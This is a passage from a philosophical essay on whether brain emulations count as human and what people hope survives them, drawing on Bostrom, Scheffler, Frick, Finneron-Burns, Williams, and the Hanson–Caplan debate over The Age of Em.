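
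√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √100 = 10

and nearly everyone is between 8 and 12 away. The averaged emulation is at zero, so it is unlike anyone who has ever lived. It would still be human in the psychological sense, because each of its traits is as ordinary as possible. People who met it would probably just find it bland.

Builders could avoid the blandness by choosing settings that vary but suit one another. This is roughly what happens when a brain develops. Genes don't specify every synapse, so each baby's brain is a new one among the many that would work. An emulation that started as such a newborn could grow up in a simulated home, learn Portuguese, fall out with its parents and make friends. It has no original to resemble, but babies aren't copies of anyone either, and we don't consider them less human for it. An emulation can therefore be human in the psychological sense without being faithful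 to any particular person.

An emulation that started as an adult but was not copied from any particular person would need invented memories. It would be badly deceived about its own past, but it would still be a human mind.

Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 6b requires an emulation to have the kind of experiences that "the particular brain being emulated" would have produced. This wording excludes an emulation that isn't based on any particular brain, perhaps by accident. The same row of their table also describes the emulation as conscious in the same way as a normal human being, which is a better standard for such an emulation.

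### Damaged emulations and damaged people

Now suppose that the scan of Anna goes badly. Her emulation can't form new memories, follow a conversation or plan a meal. It falls far short of the typical human repertoire, though everything that still works came from her. A man with a severe head injury might have lost exactly the same abilities, and he is plainly human. His case suggests an argument against any psychological test:

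1. Some people with severe brain damage lack most of the typical human repertoire.
2. These people are human.
3. So the repertoire can't be what makes someone human.

The natural reply is that the injured man is human by birth, and an emulation can't be. Many countries require immigrants to pass a language test before they become citizens, but don't take citizenship away from people born there who would fail it. The fact that some citizens would fail the test doesn't show that it is wrong for immigrants. Similarly, the argument shows that someone can be human without a typical human psychology, but not that having one would be insufficient for an emulation, which has no other way to qualify.

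This reply uncomfortably implies that the man is human and the emulation isn't, even though the two might be alike in everything they can do and, if emulations are conscious, in everything they feel.

The comparison with citizenship suggests how to soften this. An immigrant who passes the test and later forgets the language is still a citizen. Likewise, if Anna's emulation worked well for ten years before a hardware fault damaged it, we could regard it as an injured human. Even if the damage happened during the scan, the emulation might still be Anna on some theories of identity. She was human before the scan, and it would be odd if she lost that status through an injury when the man keeps his after a similar one.

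None of this applies to an emulation that wasn't copied from anyone and had the same faults from the start, since it has neither a human birth nor a human past. It might still be in pain, and that would be reason enough to help it. Hull doubted that people must all be essentially the same to have human rights, and we can likewise protect an emulation without first deciding whether to call it human.

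### A human psychology without experience

An emulation might have every human ability and feel nothing, unless one of the theories that rule this out is true. Such an emulation would meet criterion 4, which concerns only behaviour and learning. Whether it would be human in the psychological sense depends on how we describe the typical repertoire. If fear is whatever makes people sweat, run and avoid the place next time, the emulation can have it, but if fear has to be felt, the emulation lacks it, along with love, boredom and most of the other things we would put on the list.

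In the evaluative sense, the lack of experience matters much more. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how competition might remove experience from an entire society. Emulations looking for work could replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same job faster. Those that replaced more would win more work, and the process might continue until nothing resembling a human mind was left. Bostrom's extreme case, which he calls "a Disneyland without children", is a technically advanced society, far more complex than ours, in which nobody is conscious.

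Such a society could compose symphonies and prove theorems, but most people would think the worth of humanity had vanished, because nobody would be there to enjoy the music. That worth would have grown if it lay entirely in humanity's achievements. The society could have started with perfectly accurate, conscious emulations, so even a flawless scan doesn't guarantee that what we value about humanity will last.

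### What people want to survive

In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If emulations replaced biological people, our extinction would be terminal but not final, and how bad that was would depend on what we had hoped would survive.

Killing people would be terrible whoever came afterwards, so it helps to consider a case without it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that people become infertile, so everyone alive has a life of normal length but nobody comes after them. He thinks many people would lose heart, which suggests that much of what we do matters to us partly because others will live after we die.

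If emulations came after the last biological people, a composer might be consoled that there would still be listeners, but someone who had spent her life looking for a cure for cancer would not be, because emulations don't get cancer. Scheffler also thinks we want our traditions to continue and to have a place in a longer history. Emulations of our friends would know that history better than our great-great-grandchildren would, but they would also have to care about it. Continuity of values therefore matters even to someone who doesn't expect to survive as an emulation.

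The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts this with the view that we should keep humanity going to maximise the number of happy lives. On that view, a billion copies of one happy emulation would be a great achievement. Frick thinks that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it, so on his view the copies might add very little.

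Frick says that what is special about humanity includes language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. A good emulation of nobody could have the first five, but its sense of history would depend on what it learned about the past. Frick imagines successive generations of humans who don't know that any came before them, and says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Emulations of nobody that grew up without our books and stories would be in the same position. They would have human minds but would not be continuing anything of ours.

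In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns describes a similar case, the Stupid Virus, which removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or science, and she thinks humanity would have ended. This is good evidence for her claim that people want to preserve more than humanity in the biological sense.

But Finneron-Burns also rejects definitions that leave the species out. If only flourishing and achievement matter, emulations have no advantage over other machines that are happier and cleverer. She cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who accepts a similar view and argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with better lives. Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends if uploads replace us, even if they can do everything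 we do, and she adds that this would be no better than ordinary human extinction.

That last step seems too strong. If a library burns down, it's better that copies of its books exist elsewhere, even if the copies aren't the library. We can also resist Shiller's conclusion without insisting on bodies. Someone might want humanity's own songs, jokes, friendships and arguments to continue, not just whatever would be best in their place, and emulations could continue them in a way that a merely very happy alien machine could not.

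### Whose side an emulation is on

Finneron-Burns appeals to the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies matter. In *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of a lecture he gave there, Williams says that some philosophers attack loyalty to human beings as a prejudice like racism. He thinks their view rests on "a deep misconception", because it projects human attitudes onto the universe. For Williams, it is enough that humans matter more to us than other creatures do, even if they don't matter more from some cosmic point of view. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?", and that anyone who calmly weighs the aliens' case on its merits has missed the point.

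Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer disagree with Williams. Savulescu argues that loyalty to a species is more like racism than Williams admits, and that species membership is arbitrary. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against both objections.

Even if Williams is right, emulations would not obviously be on the other side. An accurate emulation of Anna would remember growing up in a human family and would think of her brother as its brother. If the aliens came, it would side with the humans. The loyalty Williams describes depends on whom we recognise as one of us, and Anna's brother might recognise the emulation more readily than he would a stranger with a human body.

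In his reply to the sociologist Steve Fuller's review of his book, Hanson says that only about half of the people who imagine entering a *Star Trek* transporter think they would be the person who comes out, while nearly all who imagine coming out think they were the person who went in. He gives no source for these figures. But if he is right that we identify more easily with those we came from than with those who come from us, emulations will think of themselves as human more readily than biological people will accept them as human.

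### Hanson's case for emulations

Hanson makes the most detailed case for treating emulations, which he calls ems, as human. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he says that ems would remember a past and look forward to a future, feel hope and shame, and have friends and lovers. Their psychology would usually be near the range of human variation. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he adds that although ems would live very differently from us, they would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

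The comparison with ancestors is persuasive, since nobody doubts that hunter-gatherers and office workers are both human. But it shows only that a strange way of life doesn't stop someone from being human. The claim that emulations would have human minds at all follows from Hanson's assumption that they are accurate.

Hanson's picture of the whole population is more troubling. He expects the number of ems to grow quickly towards trillions, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. Competition would favour people who are unusually clever, conscientious and willing to work perhaps twelve hours a day. Each em could be human in the psychological sense even if the population had lost most of the differences between people. If those differences are part of human nature, as Ramsey's account suggests, or part of what makes humanity worth preserving, testing individual ems would not reveal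 the loss.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson never earned his starting point. He complains at Econlib (2016) that *The Age of Em* tacitly assumes that "Ems are just as human as you or me", and cites as evidence how little the book says about biological people. In a second Econlib (2016) post, Caplan published Hanson's ratings of three futures on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best):

| Future | Hanson's rating |
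|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Ems arrive | 5 |
| Ems arrive, and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

The arrival of ems adds 3 points, and the loss of all biological humans subtracts 0.1. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that "an infinite population of ems" would not make up for it. In the comments, Hanson answered that a drop from 5 to 4.9 is an enormous harm if the future as a whole is enormously valuable, and that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think moral value requires oxygen atoms.

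The joke about oxygen is unfair, because Caplan could doubt that ems are conscious or be loyal to biological humans, as Williams recommends, and neither view depends on oxygen. But Caplan's reading of the ratings isn't quite fair either. Hanson gives the em future a 5 partly because ems would have a decent chance of continuing further. Someone who thought ems were worth less than people could still prefer that future if it lasted much longer.

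A reader called Jared suggested a better test in the same comments. Suppose you wake up tomorrow to find everyone in the world running on a computer, mentally unchanged, and robot bodies cost almost nothing. Nobody has lost their family or friends, and no group has replaced another. Someone who still thinks this is a catastrophe probably believes that the people have died or that the machines feel nothing. If they believe neither, their remaining objection is that the species has ended, and it is hard to see why that should trouble them so much when everyone they know is still there.

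The likeness between ems and people might not last. Fuller fears that ems would eventually find us as hard to understand as we find other primates, and so neglect us. Hanson accepts that this could happen with enough change, and thinks the age of em might last only a year or two before something even faster replaces it. He also expects engineers to keep finding useful, mostly small changes to em brains. A population of emulations could therefore start out psychologically human and gradually stop being so, even if no one thought any single change was worth refusing.
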